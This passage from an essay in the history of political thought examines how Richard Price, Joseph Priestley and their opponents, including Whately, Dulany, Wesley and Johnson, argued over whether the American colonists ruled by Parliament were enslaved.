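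Price may not have felt the difference, because he thought that only self-government could make liberty reliable. "A people will never oppress themselves", he wrote, whereas rulers with unchecked power nearly always abuse it. The only exceptions he allowed were God and some imaginary men of perfect wisdom and goodness. His claim about the people is too strong if it means that majorities never oppress minorities. He belonged to a minority himself, the Dissenters, whose ministers could be fined, imprisoned or banished under English law if they refused to sign the doctrinal articles of the Church of England. But his experience gave him some reason to trust elected bodies. When the Dissenters twice asked for repeal, the House of Commons passed the bills and the House of Lords, where the bishops sat, rejected them.

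### Who is to judge

In the *Observations*, Price asked readers who believed that Parliament governed America well to suppose that Britain was now the seat of liberty and virtue, and that able and independent men made its laws. But a time might come, he wrote, when Britain was burdened by debt, bribery had spread, and Parliament did little more than register the king's edicts. He asked whether the colonies would have to follow Britain through every such change. If someone replied that Britain governed equitably and was in no danger of decline, Price's answer was, "But will you not always say the same?"

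Part of this is a forecast, like Hopkins's about elections. But Price then asked, "Who shall judge whether we govern equitably or not?", and this question would remain even if Parliament never declined. A corrupt Parliament would describe itself just as a virtuous one does. If Parliament alone judges its own conduct, the colonists have no way to act on a different opinion, even a correct one.

Price thought the British might miss the same problem at home. After a people loses the securities for its liberty, he wrote, there is commonly "a flattering interval" in which it still enjoys that liberty, because old laws and habits take time to wear away. He believed Britain had reached this interval. Its people still had more civil and religious liberty than almost any other people in history, but they owed it largely to the temper of the times and the leniency of their governors. Like Dickinson's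 image of a fire inside the house, this account makes the forecast hard to refute. But it explains why someone might worry about the constitution of a country where daily life was pleasant and free.

Price thought that people under unfree governments could still have some protection. An absolute king may be afraid to break laws and customs that have become sacred with age. Price counted this fear as a trace of liberty, since the king is afraid only because the people have not been completely subdued and "have still some controul" over him. By this standard, the colonists had shown that they were not wholly enslaved when their protests forced the repeal of the Stamp Act. For Price, the most slavish governments are those where only the rulers' own discretion and humanity prevent oppression.

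Price thought dependence damages people even when no one oppresses them. A man who knows that his property is secure and that he governs himself has a sense of dignity that spurs him on. Price asked what could be more humiliating than to look up from birth to "a creature no better than ourselves as the master of our fortunes". People in that position, he wrote, become afraid to speak or even think about the questions that matter most, and the quiet of their country is "the stillness of midnight". As evidence, he contrasted the brilliance of ancient Greece with its condition under the Turks. That contrast proves very little, because much besides the form of government had changed in two thousand years. If he was right, though, even a mild master harms his subjects, and he may never notice because they would be quiet and give him no trouble.

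### Slavery from outside and from within

Price sorted all governments into three kinds: a whole community governs itself, an outside power governs it, or one part of it governs the rest. He counted only the first as liberty, and called the second external slavery and the third internal slavery.

To show what external slavery is like, Price asked his readers to imagine a distant state making Britain's laws and disposing of its property. They would think themselves miserable. They would feel insulted if someone tried to reconcile them to it by saying that they and the distant state were really one community, though they had no voice in its legislature. Price added that it would make no difference if Britain kept a free constitution for its internal affairs, so long as the distant state could alter or suspend it. This point applies to the colonies, which had their own assemblies. He wrote of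 the power that Parliament claimed in the Declaratory Act, "I defy any one to express slavery in stronger language".

Internal slavery was the more common kind in history. Under absolute kings and hereditary nobles, Price wrote, a people passes from father to son like "cattle upon an estate". But a country can have an elected legislature and still be enslaved, and he gave four conditions that representation must meet if it is to make a people free:

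1. It must be complete, so that no part of the country and no class of men goes unrepresented. If Scotland had no members in Parliament, Scotland would not be free, and it would be wrong to call Britain free either.
2. The voters must choose freely. If rich or powerful men can command or buy seats, they are not representatives at all.
3. The representatives must themselves be free once elected. If a higher will directs them, that will governs the state.
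4. They must serve short terms and answer to their constituents for everything they do. Otherwise the voters only name, every few years, the masters whom they will serve.

Britain did badly on all four. It had nearly six million inhabitants, but by the figures Price used, 5,723 people, most of them poor, elected half of the House of Commons. The House had recently excluded a member elected by the voters of Middlesex and given his seat to a rival with fewer votes. Parliaments could now last seven years, up from three. On the third condition, Price cited a Commons committee's report on the government's secret spending, which came to £279,444 in the ten years to August 1717 and about £1.38 million in the ten years to February 1742. Some of the later sum paid newspaper printers and writers who supported the ministry.

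These conditions concern the elected part of the government, and Price was willing to have a king and a hereditary upper house beside it. He thought they could add useful checks and vigour, provided that the elected house could veto any public measure and that only it could impose taxes. He most feared an assembly that still looked representative but no longer was. He said it might be better to live under one man's will with no representation at all, because a corrupt assembly disguises slavery and lends its authority to measures that a king would not dare to take alone.

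### Why a distant master is worse

Price thought Britain itself was partly enslaved, but he argued that Americans lacked a protection that even Englishmen without a vote had. The men who taxed an Englishman, he said, paid the same taxes and lived under the same laws, so they could not put him under arbitrary power without putting themselves under it too. They could impose such power on America without being subject to it themselves, and Price pointed to Canada, where the Quebec Act of 1774 had made the king "a despot" over a country almost as large as half of Europe.

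Hopkins had made a similar point about who pays the taxes. Price added several reasons why rule by another country is worse than rule by a despot at home, with "little or nothing to check rapacity". The rulers and their subjects never meet, so they have none of the fellow-feeling that private people have for each other. The governing country does not see the suffering its laws cause, and it cannot judge how much its subjects can bear. Its interests are also largely opposed to theirs, because the more they pay, the less it has to. And when a whole nation shares the blame for a cruel act, nobody in it feels much disgrace.

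Such a power is also harder to limit or escape. Laws and customs can restrain a despot at home, but Price could not see what would limit one state's authority over another. That authority is bounded only by the ruling state's discretion, so it must be "indefinite and absolute". A united and determined people may soon bring down a single tyrant, but to bring down another state they must fight a dreadful and probably unequal war. A succession of despots will sometimes include a good one, while a ruling nation or assembly goes on much as before. Finally, Price thought that only soldiers could make a country obey laws in which it had no voice.

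In the second tract Price compared such a province to a plantation with an absent owner. He argued that a master may keep his slaves weak so that they cannot free themselves, but that his interest and humanity lead him to treat them moderately enough to keep them useful. These motives work best when the slaves live in his household, under his eye. On a distant plantation he knows little about them and must trust "rapacious servants" to manage them. A province's governors and customs officers correspond to these servants. But Price gave no evidence that a resident owner's slaves fared well, and he assumed a good deal about the humanity of slave owners.

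Price relied on the Scottish philosopher David Hume for the claim that free nations make the worst masters. Hume had called it a universal axiom in politics that the provinces of absolute monarchies are "always better treated than those of free states". The Roman republic had tyrannised over its provinces, but their burden grew lighter under the emperors, and even Domitian, one of the worst, took care to prevent oppression there. Carthage, another republic, had taken half the produce of the land from its subjects in Africa and charged them other taxes as well. Price might have added a modern case from his first tract, where he said that Englishmen in India had depopulated whole kingdoms and ruined millions by plunder.

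But Hume's "always" fits the American colonies badly. They belonged to a free state, and before the 1770s they were lightly taxed and largely self-governing. Price himself called Pennsylvania "one of the happiest countries under heaven" before the war reached it. He could have replied that the colonies had prospered because Britain seldom tried to govern them. That is plausible, but then the axiom holds only for provinces that a free state tries to govern.

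Most of these reasons are predictions about how a distant state will treat its subjects. Only the point about discretion concerns the power itself. Some of the other reasons would no longer apply if the state sent honest observers to its province and itself paid every tax it imposed there, yet the province would still be enslaved by Price's definition. He seems to have seen this, since he said these reasons make such slavery *worse* than other kinds, and he believed he had already shown that it was slavery.

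### The imagined province

Many colonists had lived for generations under a royal governor and an elected assembly, and it was natural to think that this mixture gave them enough liberty. Price invented a province to show why it could not last. The people elect an assembly, and the assembly chooses a council. The distant state appoints the governor and the judges, but the province pays them. Juries are fairly chosen. Everyone seems to have a share in the government, and the officials have reason to care what the people think. But the distant state keeps a legislative power over the whole arrangement. Price thought that the following would then happen:

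1. The distant state passes laws that offend the province.
2. The assembly protests, the magistrates do not carry out the laws, and juries refuse to convict anyone for breaking them. The laws become empty words.
3. To make itself obeyed, the state takes over the pay of the governor, the council and the judges, and makes their appointment and their continuance in office depend on itself alone.
4. It changes the way of choosing juries, so as to have more influence over them. On the pretext that a fair trial is impossible in the province, it may ship the accused to its own territory.
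5. It forbids public meetings, except at times and for purposes that it has approved.
6. No people would put up with this for an hour unless an army compelled them, so the state sends one.

The distant state in Price's story need not be very wicked. It is dishonest about the trials, but it aims throughout to enforce laws that it believes it has a right to make, and Price said that it would "naturally be led" to take control of the officials. The same institutions that made the province look free get in the state's way. A jury that can refuse to convict, for example, protects the province by obstructing the state. As long as the state insists on having the last word, it will want to remove such obstructions.

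Price called the recent history of Massachusetts "a perfect exemplification" of all this. But he evidently based the province he described on Massachusetts, where the Coercive Acts had already taken most of these steps, including a change in how the colony chose its juries. The match therefore cannot confirm his theory as a successful prediction would. Britain's treatment of judges gave him better evidence. Its own judges had held office during good behaviour since the reign of William III, and Parliament secured their salaries by law in the first year of George III's reign. The British thought this independence essential to justice at home, but their government made judges in America depend on the king for their pay and their places.

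His claim that such a constitution cannot last is also too strong. By Price's own account, Britain had let the colonies tax and govern themselves under their charters for almost a century. The trouble started only when Parliament passed laws that the colonists would not accept, and even then Parliament could back down, as it did in 1766 when it repealed the Stamp Act after the colonists resisted. The story shows what is likely to happen if a superior power insists on obedience, but a tactful power might avoid that for a long time. Price would have said that the province was not free in the meantime, because its constitution survived only as long as the distant state chose to leave it alone.

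### Conquest, agreement and gratitude

The argument so far shows that a country under another's legislature is enslaved, but not that Britain had no right to rule America. Price considered and rejected three ways a state could gain the right to rule another that it did not represent: conquest, agreement and past favours.

Price argued that conquest gives no right to govern, because violence cannot create a right. Rome had no more right to govern its provinces than thieves have to the houses they break into. Even a people that wins a just defensive war is entitled only to compensation for the injury and reasonable security against another.

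Price argued that a people cannot lawfully give an outside power the right to make its laws and dispose of its property, even by agreement. Agreement is harder to dismiss, because a country that agrees to another's rule might seem to be following its own will. Price compared civil liberty to religious liberty, which no people can lawfully give up by letting others prescribe its faith. Even if every colonial charter had contained a clause accepting Parliament's supremacy, he argued, the colonists would be no more bound by it than by a promise to go naked or to expose themselves to wolves and tigers.

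The analogy has a weak point. People can keep a promise to pay another country's taxes, however unwise, but they may be unable to keep a promise to accept someone else's creed, because nobody can believe a doctrine just by promising to. Price therefore needed other reasons, and he gave some in the second tract. A people that gives up its liberty, he argued, hands its new rulers powers of life and death and lets them use it as an instrument of injustice, since they can arm it against its neighbours. It does this to its descendants as well as to itself.

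The last reason, and probably the best, is Price's claim that liberty is a blessing that "no one generation of men can give up for another". If the ancestors of the British had been mad enough to subject themselves to a foreign country, he said, their descendants would not have been obliged to remain so. Any nation that has lost its liberty through the weakness of earlier generations may take it back as soon as it can. He advised such a nation to weigh the suffering a struggle would cause and the results of defeat, but also to remember that the suffering would end and that slavery might not.

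He was less definite about the people who make the agreement. A surrender of liberty, he wrote, would bind either no one or only the individuals who made it. If it binds those individuals, a people could put itself under another's rule for one lifetime, and its children could decide again. Price's remarks about servants suggest a way to choose between the two. A man who agrees to work under another's direction is exercising his liberty, because "he will always have it in his power to quit the service". On that view, an agreement is void if the people who made it cannot leave. A country that could withdraw from another's rule whenever it liked would be more like a servant than a slave.

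British writers also often appealed to gratitude, since Britain had gone deeply into debt in a war that protected the colonies. Price doubted that the colonists owed Britain anything on balance. They had fought beside the British, bought British goods at British prices, and accepted restraints on their own trade. But he argued that the size of the debt did not matter, because whatever the favour, "Liberty is too dear a price for it". A country that has received help ought to make some return if it can, but if it did so by giving up control of its property, it would have nothing of its own left to give and would lose "the power of ever afterwards exercising gratitude". If a benefactor can take whatever he thinks he deserves, he is collecting a tax. Price reminded his readers that Britain had done a great deal for Hanover, the German state that its king also ruled, and that nobody thought Parliament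 could tax the Hanoverians for it.

Price gave a similar answer to the claim that Britain was the "parent state". The English had come from Germany, but no German state had a right to tax them. If the comparison with a family held, Britain should have relaxed its authority as the colonies grew up. Instead it had behaved "like mad parents" and tightened its control when they were nearly grown. The colonies already had two million people, and Price expected them to have twice Britain's population in fifty or sixty years. He asked whether a whole continent would still have to hold everything it valued at the discretion of a few people across the Atlantic, and, if that would be unreasonable then, what made it reasonable now.

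Price, like the Americans, treated the regulation of trade separately, and he said in a note that he had confined his argument to taxation and internal legislation. He knew that others went further, because the same note quotes the Irish writer William Molyneux, who in 1698 defined slavery as "being bound by a law to which I do not consent" and went on to deny that England could regulate even Ireland's trade. Price gave no reason for leaving trade out, and his own definition of slavery makes no exception for trade laws.

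The omission caused Price some difficulty at the end of his first tract, where he published an offer that a committee of Congress had drafted in June 1775 but Congress never adopted. If Britain allowed the colonies free trade, they would pay a yearly sum towards its national debt for a hundred years. If it refused, they would make a covenant to let it regulate their commerce for the same period. Price thought this showed how easily Britain could have had peace, and he was probably right. But nearly everyone living under the covenant by 1875 would have been born after it was made, and their great-grandparents could not, by his own rule, have given up their liberty for them.

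## Joseph Priestley: the power to take one penny is the power to take the last

Price used the phrase "civil liberty" to mean a community's power to make its own laws. His friend Priestley had earlier used it, in *Essay on the First Principles of Government* (1768, enlarged in 1771), to mean a person's power over his own actions. Priestley valued a share in government mainly because it protects that power. He still thought Parliament should not tax Americans, and he wrote that the first scheme for doing so showed "a gross inattention to the very first principles of liberty". But he also held that everything a state does should be judged by the happiness of its members. That makes it harder for him than for Price to say what is wrong with a ruler who keeps people happy.

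People now remember Joseph Priestley (1733–1804) mostly as the discoverer of oxygen. Skjönsberg, in *Joseph Priestley's Two Concepts of Liberty*, calls him perhaps the most prominent Unitarian minister of the period. He wrote two short works on the American dispute for a wide public. He signed the first, *The Present State of Liberty in Great Britain and Her Colonies* (1769), "An Englishman". The 24-page pamphlet cost threepence, or twenty shillings (a fifth off) for a hundred copies to give away. The second, *An address to Protestant dissenters of all denominations* (1774), was about the coming parliamentary election. Franklin encouraged him to publish it, according to *Priestly and Liberty*, and a Philadelphia edition appeared the same year. Bonwick (1983) adds that the two men often talked politics in the months before the war. After that Priestley kept silent in public and so escaped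 the venomous criticism that Price attracted by speaking out.

### One penny and the last penny

Priestley wrote that so long as the people who impose a tax bear an equal share of it, "there will be no complaint". If they exempt themselves, he argued, there is tyranny, and a man who submits to a penny tax of this kind "is liable to have the last penny he has extorted from him". As the word "liable" suggests, Priestley, like Dickinson, objected to what the payer could be made to pay rather than to the size of this year's tax. Pettit has therefore been able to cite him as an early source for the idea of domination.

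Suppose two men each own a pound, which was 240 pence, and each pays a penny in tax. The first man's tax is set by an assembly that he and his neighbours elect and whose members pay it too. The second man's is set by a legislature across the ocean, which he has no vote for and whose members don't pay it. The next year, both legislatures consider a tax of 120 pence. Members of the first would have to pay it themselves, and the voters could turn them out, so it will pass only if most people think the purpose is worth it. The second legislature can pass it whenever it likes, and could just as easily take the full 240. The two men's tax receipts for the first year are identical, but the second man keeps his remaining 239 pence only as long as the legislature chooses not to take them.

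The first man is not completely safe either, since a majority can outvote him, but he has some protection because the majority must pay the same tax. Dickinson had based his penny argument on the claim that a right to tax has no limit, whereas Priestley's depended on whether the people imposing a tax also pay it. If Parliament had laid one tax on Britain and America at the same rate, Dickinson's objection would still have applied, but by the reasoning in Priestley's sentence nobody would have had grounds to complain.

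Priestley probably did not mean to go that far. A legislature can tax everyone at the same rate and still choose to tax things that only some people use. A uniform duty on molasses, for example, would have fallen heavily on Rhode Island's distillers and hardly at all on an English landowner. Priestley saw this danger at home. He thought that gentlemen as rich as the members of the House of Commons had nothing to fear from its taxes, but that poorer people, especially those without votes, might bear an unequal share of the burden. Taxpayers can therefore rely on equal taxation much more easily if they have some control over the people who decide what to tax.

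Legislators who exempt themselves from a tax may also profit from it. Suppose a government needs 1,000 pence a year and has 1,000 taxpayers at home, so each pays a penny. If it takes a halfpenny from each of 1,000 colonists, the bill at home falls by half. If it takes a penny from each colonist, people at home pay nothing, and anything more it takes is extra money to spend. Hopkins had based his forecast about British elections on this incentive.

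Priestley imagined a law excusing members of both houses of Parliament from all taxes. He said this could never happen, because every man in the nation "would lay his hand upon his sword". Members did pay taxes, and Britons paid far more than Americans did, but members were already exempt, in effect, from the duties they laid on America. So were most British taxpayers, who therefore had much less reason to be angry.

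The step from one penny to the last follows only if nothing limits the power. The owner of a toll bridge may be licensed to charge a penny and no more. A traveller has no say in the toll, but the owner cannot take his other pennies. In the American case, the Declaratory Act claimed a power without limits for Parliament.

Priestley reasoned the same way about the length of parliaments. A parliament elected for three years had once extended its own term to seven. He argued that it could have used the same authority to extend the term to fourteen years or make itself perpetual. Parliament had not gone beyond seven in the half-century since, but this doesn't refute him, because his point was about what it could do.

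### Two kinds of liberty

Priestley divided liberty into civil and political. He called the division an "innovation" and apologised for it by saying that clear ideas on the subject were important. Civil liberty is the power over their own actions that members of a state keep and that officials must not infringe. Political liberty is the power to hold public office, or at least to vote for those who do. A man starts with all his civil liberty, gives up part of it when he enters society, and may or may not get political liberty in exchange.

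A person can have much of one kind of liberty and little of the other. A democracy may regulate everything its citizens do, and then, Priestley said, each citizen's only consolation is the chance of "playing the tyrant in his turn". An absolute king may leave his subjects alone. Priestley thought the number of rulers and the length of their rule mattered much less than how far their power extended over private life and whether they used it uniformly and predictably.

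By this account the colonists of 1763 had a great deal of civil liberty. They also had political liberty in their own assemblies, but none with respect to Parliament. Priestley wrote that a man shut out of office and voting has no share in the government, and that his own conduct, wherever society interferes with it, "is, in all cases, directed by others". He used the term "political slavery" for the extreme case, where one person or a very few keep everyone else from holding the chief offices or voting on who holds them. Like Sidney's definition of slavery, this one doesn't mention bad treatment.

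Priestley explained the connection between political and civil liberty by supposing that all political power in Britain passed to one man. If the laws and the way officials applied them stayed the same, the people "would find no difference". But the monarch could now change the laws, and might come to think it in his interest to do so. In general, Priestley wrote, governors consult the people's interest only when it is also their own, "because governors are but men". If the people have a share in the legislature, they can control the chief magistrate, and the laws will probably stay good. Priestley therefore called political liberty "the chief guard" of civil liberty, and said this was the principal reason it was worth fighting for. Skjönsberg therefore reads him as valuing political liberty as a means of protecting civil liberty.

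Dickinson and Price would have said that the British became slaves the day they lost their share of power. Priestley could agree that they were in political slavery from that day, but he thought they had lost security for something they still had. This also explains why he did not want everyone to have an equal vote. He thought it might be better if extremely dependent people could not vote for the highest magistrates, because their votes would only add to the power of the men they depended on. He suggested that they might vote for the lowest officers and gain a say in the higher posts as they grew richer.

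### Why a contented people might need a vote

Priestley wrote that the good and happiness of a state's members, by which he meant the majority of them, is "the great standard" for everything relating to the state. He said that even justice and truthfulness have nothing excellent in them apart from their relation to human happiness.

A province might have light taxes, stable laws, and contented people who know how they are governed, but no vote for the legislature that rules it. By Priestley's definition its people are in political slavery, but by his standard of happiness it isn't obvious that anything is wrong. To say that something is, he has to show that they are, or later will be, less happy than they would be with a vote.

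Priestley's most developed argument is that such a government will not stay mild. Nobody can define the boundaries of very great power exactly, he reasoned, so a ruler who wants to extend them will eventually find opportunities. He argued that the more accomplished such rulers were, the more dangerous they would be in a free state, and he asked what nation could have kept its freedom under three princes in a row like Henry IV of France, Henry VII of England or Frederick the Great of Prussia. He thought only the fear of a revolt in favour of some rival could keep such men within bounds.

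But Priestley admitted that a people can have some security without any political liberty. He thought public opinion restrained even absolute kings in civilised countries. If a European prince tried to cut off a man's head for sport, people would think him mad and put the next heir in his place without a fight. A rich gentleman therefore had much less to fear in France or Denmark than in Turkey.

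Priestley quoted an account of a people who seem to have had no vote and no fear of higher taxes. The traveller Pierre Poivre had reported that the Chinese owned their land freely and paid a tenth of its produce, which had been the empire's only tax since the monarchy began. According to Poivre, no emperor thought of raising it, and no subject worried that one might. He contrasted the Chinese with the Siamese, who each owed the king six months' labour a year without wages or food. Priestley used these passages to show that agriculture improves where property is secure. He did not mention that the Chinese farmers, as Poivre described them, owed their security to custom and not to any share in government. Poivre's picture was probably too rosy, but Priestley accepted it, and it counts against any claim that people without political liberty are bound to lose their civil liberty.

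Priestley's remarks about shame make his case stronger for America than for China. Members of the Commons spent much of each summer among their friends in the country, he observed, and would have been too ashamed to face them after passing a law that injured people like themselves. But they did pass oppressive game laws, because they never talked to the poor, apart from their own dependants. They met Americans even less often than they met the English poor. Priestley said that where a people has no political liberty at all, he would rather have one ruler than many, because the members of an assembly "keep one another in countenance" when they do something shameful. So it was little comfort to the colonists that their distant ruler was an elected body.

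All of this is prediction, and a guarantee that the province's rulers would never change would answer it.

### What dependence does to people

Like Price, Priestley thought dependence harms people even while the ruler behaves well. He wrote that a sense of political or civil slavery makes a man "think meanly of himself" and checks every bold or enterprising thought. Such a man always has "some unknown evil to fear, though it should never come", so he cannot fully enjoy anything he has. Liberty benefits a free man even if he rarely has occasion to use it, because it gives him a constant feeling of his own power and importance.

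This is a better answer to the hard case, because a guarantee of low taxes would not restore a man's sense of his own importance. But the harm comes from a *sense* of slavery. In his *Lectures on History and General Policy* (1788), which Skjönsberg quotes, Priestley again wrote of a man "who is sensible that he is at the disposal of others". A man who never thinks about his position, or who trusts his rulers completely, will not feel this dread, and Poivre's Chinese farmers did not. By Priestley's definition they would still be in political slavery, so the dread cannot be what makes people slaves.

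Priestley could reply that the condition produces such contentment. He thought even the poorest people have some ambition, unless "a continual habit of slavery" has destroyed it. He also said the English poor of the Middle Ages put up with gross abuse because they had no idea they had rights. He evidently meant more by happiness than an absence of complaints, since he described the enjoyments of people who feel enslaved as "of a lower kind", nearer to those of animals. So a province might be satisfied and still be much less happy than its people could be.

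He had little good evidence that this happens under a mild government. He quoted Lady Mary Wortley Montagu, who found the free towns of Germany clean, busy and cheerful, and the towns under absolute princes shabby and full of beggars. But the free towns may have prospered for other reasons, such as trade. He also quoted an account of Saxony, where fifty men in every sizeable town had to take turns at night, five at a time, ringing bells to scare deer away from the corn, because the court loved hunting. The Saxons had good reason to complain, so their case isn't evidence about subjects whom a ruler treats kindly.

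The colonists are an awkward example for Priestley. They had lived for generations under a Parliament they did not elect, yet few in London thought them timid. He could have answered that their own assemblies had kept their spirit up, and that Parliament had interfered too little for anyone to feel dependent on it. That answer is reasonable, but it implies that a people with enough local self-government may keep its spirit even when a distant legislature holds final power over it.

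### Schooling by the state

Priestley made the rest of his case in a dispute about schools. John Brown, an Anglican clergyman, wanted the law to prescribe a code of education that would fix the right religious, moral and political principles in every child's mind. He admired Sparta, where public officers took children from their fathers and trained them for the state. Brown said his code would serve the "great end of public happiness", so Priestley could not refute him just by appealing to happiness.

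Priestley replied that nobody yet knew enough to write such a code. Education is an art, he said, and people perfect an art by trying many methods and making many mistakes. If the state picks one method too early, it makes that method's faults permanent. He compared fixing education in its infancy to forbidding anyone to make a child's clothes bigger. He also asked his readers to suppose that King Alfred, whom he took to be the founder of Oxford, had fixed the teaching there forever. The method might have been excellent in Alfred's day, but Priestley thought it would have been the worst in the world by the eighteenth century.

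He also valued variety for its own sake. One method of education would produce only one kind of person, and he preferred the varied Athenians to the uniform Spartans. He pointed out that gardeners would never have grown their finest flowers and fruits if someone had confined them to approved methods. He thought parents would suffer as much from officials choosing their children's education as from officials choosing their wives.

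His last objection to Brown was that the king's ministers would end up choosing England's teachers, who would raise children to agree with the ministers. Opposition would disappear, and despotism would follow. If rulers can form people's opinions in this way, a province's contentment is poor evidence that its government is good.

Priestley extended his argument about improvement even to government imposed by God. Otis, Paine and Price had all made an exception for God when they condemned unlimited power. Priestley thought that God had meant human beings to be "self taught" as far as possible, learning from their own experience and mistakes. He inferred that even the best form of government, if God had imposed it, "would not have answered the end of its institution". His concern here was human progress, so he said only that such a government would fail to do people the good it was meant to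 do, not that they would be slaves under it.

But this argument protects civil liberty much better than political liberty. Priestley objected to a single plan that leaves no room for experiment. An unelected ruler could agree with his book and let people teach, worship and farm as they liked. Priestley would have objected just as strongly if an elected assembly had adopted Brown's code by a large majority. In the 1760s, Parliament was taxing the colonists' molasses and paper and had no plan for their schools, so he would have had to stretch this argument a good deal to use it against the taxes.

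### Slavery or bad policy

These arguments give a mildly governed people strong practical reasons to want political power, but each reason depends on facts that could turn out otherwise. They show that living under a mild master is unwise, usually very unwise, but not that it is slavery. Priestley reaches that conclusion only through his definition of political slavery, which has nothing to do with happiness. If happiness is the only standard, calling the contented province enslaved correctly describes its constitution but leaves open whether anything is wrong with it.

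Priestley said that every man has a natural right to free himself from whatever others have imposed on him without his consent, and that this right is "founded on a regard to the general good". He thought of property in the same way. It belongs to a person because general rules made for everyone's benefit assign it to him. A man keeps his coat even on a day when someone else would enjoy it more, because people live better under a firm rule of property than under case-by-case judgements. A firm rule against power without consent might likewise serve human happiness best, given how often rulers overrate their own goodness. A ruler who broke the rule would then wrong his subjects even if he made them happy.

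That is probably the best defence of Priestley's position, and it would explain why he could call taking a penny tyranny. But he did not believe that rules hold whatever the consequences. When lawyers defended old forms of government by precedent, he asked what becomes of the obligation of general rules if they are "a greater grievance than the violation of them". A benevolent ruler could ask him the same question. If the ruler could prove that his subjects were happier without a vote, and would remain so, Priestley's own principle would require an exception in their case. Priestley could doubt the proof, as he had every reason to do with Parliament, but unlike Price he could not call it irrelevant.

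## The case for Parliament: subjects who are not restrained are not slaves

Priestley thought a people without a vote could not count on good government for long. Parliament's defenders could answer that most of the British had no vote, yet Britain was famous for its liberty.

### Most Britons had no vote either

Thomas Whately, a secretary to the Treasury who had drafted the Stamp Act, wrote in *The Regulations Lately Made Concerning the Colonies* (1765) that nine tenths of the people of Britain chose no member of Parliament. The right to vote depended on holding certain kinds of property or living in particular towns, so a man with a valuable lease or a fortune in government stock might have no vote. Women and minors could not vote, however much land they owned. Leeds, Halifax, Birmingham and Manchester had no members of their own in the Commons.

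Whately denied that Parliament taxed all these people without their consent. He argued that a member of the Commons represents all the commons of Great Britain, rather than acting as the agent of the voters who chose him, and must put their interests ahead of his own borough's. In this sense every British subject is virtually represented, and a merchant in Boston is in the same position as a merchant in Manchester. If Whately was right, the colonial argument fails at its second step, because Parliament's will is not someone else's will.

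Otis replied the same year that if Manchester and Birmingham had no members, they ought to have some. Price later argued similarly, telling British non-voters that they were partly enslaved. The reply is consistent, but it implies that a great many people were partly enslaved and had never noticed.

Daniel Dulany, a Maryland lawyer who later refused to support independence, found a better answer in *Considerations on the Propriety of Imposing Taxes in the British Colonies* (1765). He granted that virtual representation might work inside Britain. Voters, non-voters and members of Parliament all lived there under the same taxes, so Parliament could not oppress the non-voters without oppressing the voters too. A weaver in Manchester would have no vote against a heavy beer tax, for example, but it would anger voters in the next town just as much. The colonists had no such protection. A tax on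 America might not affect a single English voter, and, as Hopkins had also warned, an oppressive one might even be popular in England. Dulany added that an Englishman without a vote could get one by buying the right property, but a colonist, however rich, could not unless he left America.

John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, was still using Whately's argument eleven years later. In *Some Observations on Liberty* (1776), he told Price that the Americans were taxed by themselves "in the very same sense that nine-tenths of us are". He also answered Dulany's last point. When an imagined opponent says that Englishmen may have a voice in Parliament if they like, Wesley replies, "No; they cannot, any more than the Americans." That was true of most labourers, who would never own a freehold.

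Wesley also mocked the claim that every blade of grass in England had a representative. He said he had thought members of Parliament represented men, and asked whether Edmund Burke, who sat for Bristol, represented its buildings, the ground under them, or its inhabitants. The phrase about the grass deserved this, but Wesley never addressed the sensible idea behind it, which was Dulany's point that all the land in Britain lay in some constituency, where the voters paid the land tax along with everyone else.

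Whately showed that the lack of a vote cannot by itself prove that the colonists were slaves, unless most Britons were slaves too. Dulany showed that the colonists were still worse off than the people of Manchester, but only because they lacked a protection that has nothing to do with control. His Manchester weaver is safe because voters would suffer with him under a bad law. Sidney would have said that the weaver still lives at the will of others. If Dulany thought such a man was free, he could not also hold that everyone without control over the laws is a slave.

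### A final authority in every state

Johnson thought representation was secondary. In *Taxation No Tyranny* (1775) he argued that every society must contain some power whose decisions nobody can appeal. Without one, only force can settle a disagreement between two authorities. This power must also be unlimited, because anyone who could enforce a limit on it would be supreme instead. Johnson admitted that such a power can do wrong, but he thought nobody could lawfully resist it. In his view, the colonists had to either obey Parliament in everything, including taxes, or stop being British subjects.

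Johnson rejected the colonists' complaint that they had never consented. He argued that people are born under a government and accept it by living there, and that hardly anyone consents in any other way. The first settlers had left England by choice, he said, and if they lost a vote by leaving, they had presumably decided that America was worth it. To show what followed from the American principles, he imagined the people of Cornwall holding their own congress and announcing, in the language of the Philadelphia congress, that they would no longer obey Parliament.

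The Cornish joke is weaker than it looks because Cornwall elected 44 members of the House of Commons, more than any other county. Few places in the empire had less reason to make the American complaint. Price had also answered the argument about the settlers by saying that no generation can give up the liberty of the next. Most colonists alive in 1775 had been born in America and had never given up a vote in England.

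The argument about sovereignty is much harder to dismiss. Wesley, who had published a shortened version of Johnson's pamphlet under his own name in 1775, used this argument well against Price. Price had challenged anyone to express slavery in stronger language than the Declaratory Act, which claimed that Parliament could bind the colonies in all cases whatsoever. Wesley replied that Parliament could bind Englishmen in all cases too, as could every other supreme government: "Certainly, in all cases, or in none." He thought Parliament had always had this power over the colonies, and had not declared it earlier because nobody had disputed it.

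Wesley then pointed out an inconsistency in Price's position. Price had ended his first tract by proposing that Parliament make peace by giving up taxing the colonies and respecting their charters. But Wesley wrote that Price's arguments, if they proved anything, proved that the colonies had a right to make all their own laws, and that an exemption from taxes would give them only a small part of that right. The same objection applies to Hopkins, Otis and Dickinson, who all left Parliament in charge of trade.

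In reply to the rest of the argument, Price agreed that someone must have the last word, but he wrote in his *Additional Observations on the Nature and Value of Civil Liberty* that "the will of the community alone ought to govern". On this view, the state governs its magistrates and pays them wages, as it pays the men who mend its roads, and a king is only its first executive officer. Johnson's argument shows that a final authority must exist somewhere, but not that the final authority over Massachusetts must sit in London, or that it makes no difference to the people of Massachusetts whether they have any part in it.

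Dulany's point about shared burdens also answers Wesley's question about what was peculiar in the Declaratory Act. Parliament's members and their voters were bound by the laws it made for England but not by those it made for America. Parliament did claim authority over both in the same words, and Wesley was right that Price made too much of the wording.

Johnson's assumption that authority cannot be divided also looks doubtful. For several generations the colonial assemblies had set taxes while Parliament regulated trade, and the empire had worked reasonably well. In 1787 the Americans wrote a constitution that gave some powers to a central government and left others to the states. A defender of Johnson could reply that the power to amend that constitution was then the supreme one. That may be so, but an amendment needs the agreement of most of the states, whereas Parliament could do anything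 by a majority vote.

### A cornerstone of Bentham's system

The writers who replied to Price in 1776 went further than Johnson, because they disputed the meaning of the word liberty. The bibliography in Skinner (2025) lists at least nine pamphlets from 1776 and 1777 with Price's name in the title, including one that answered Wesley. Skinner sees this as the moment when many writers on the imperial side argued that the colonists and their friends had misunderstood what it is to lose one's liberty. They objected that a person becomes unfree only when something restrains him from acting.

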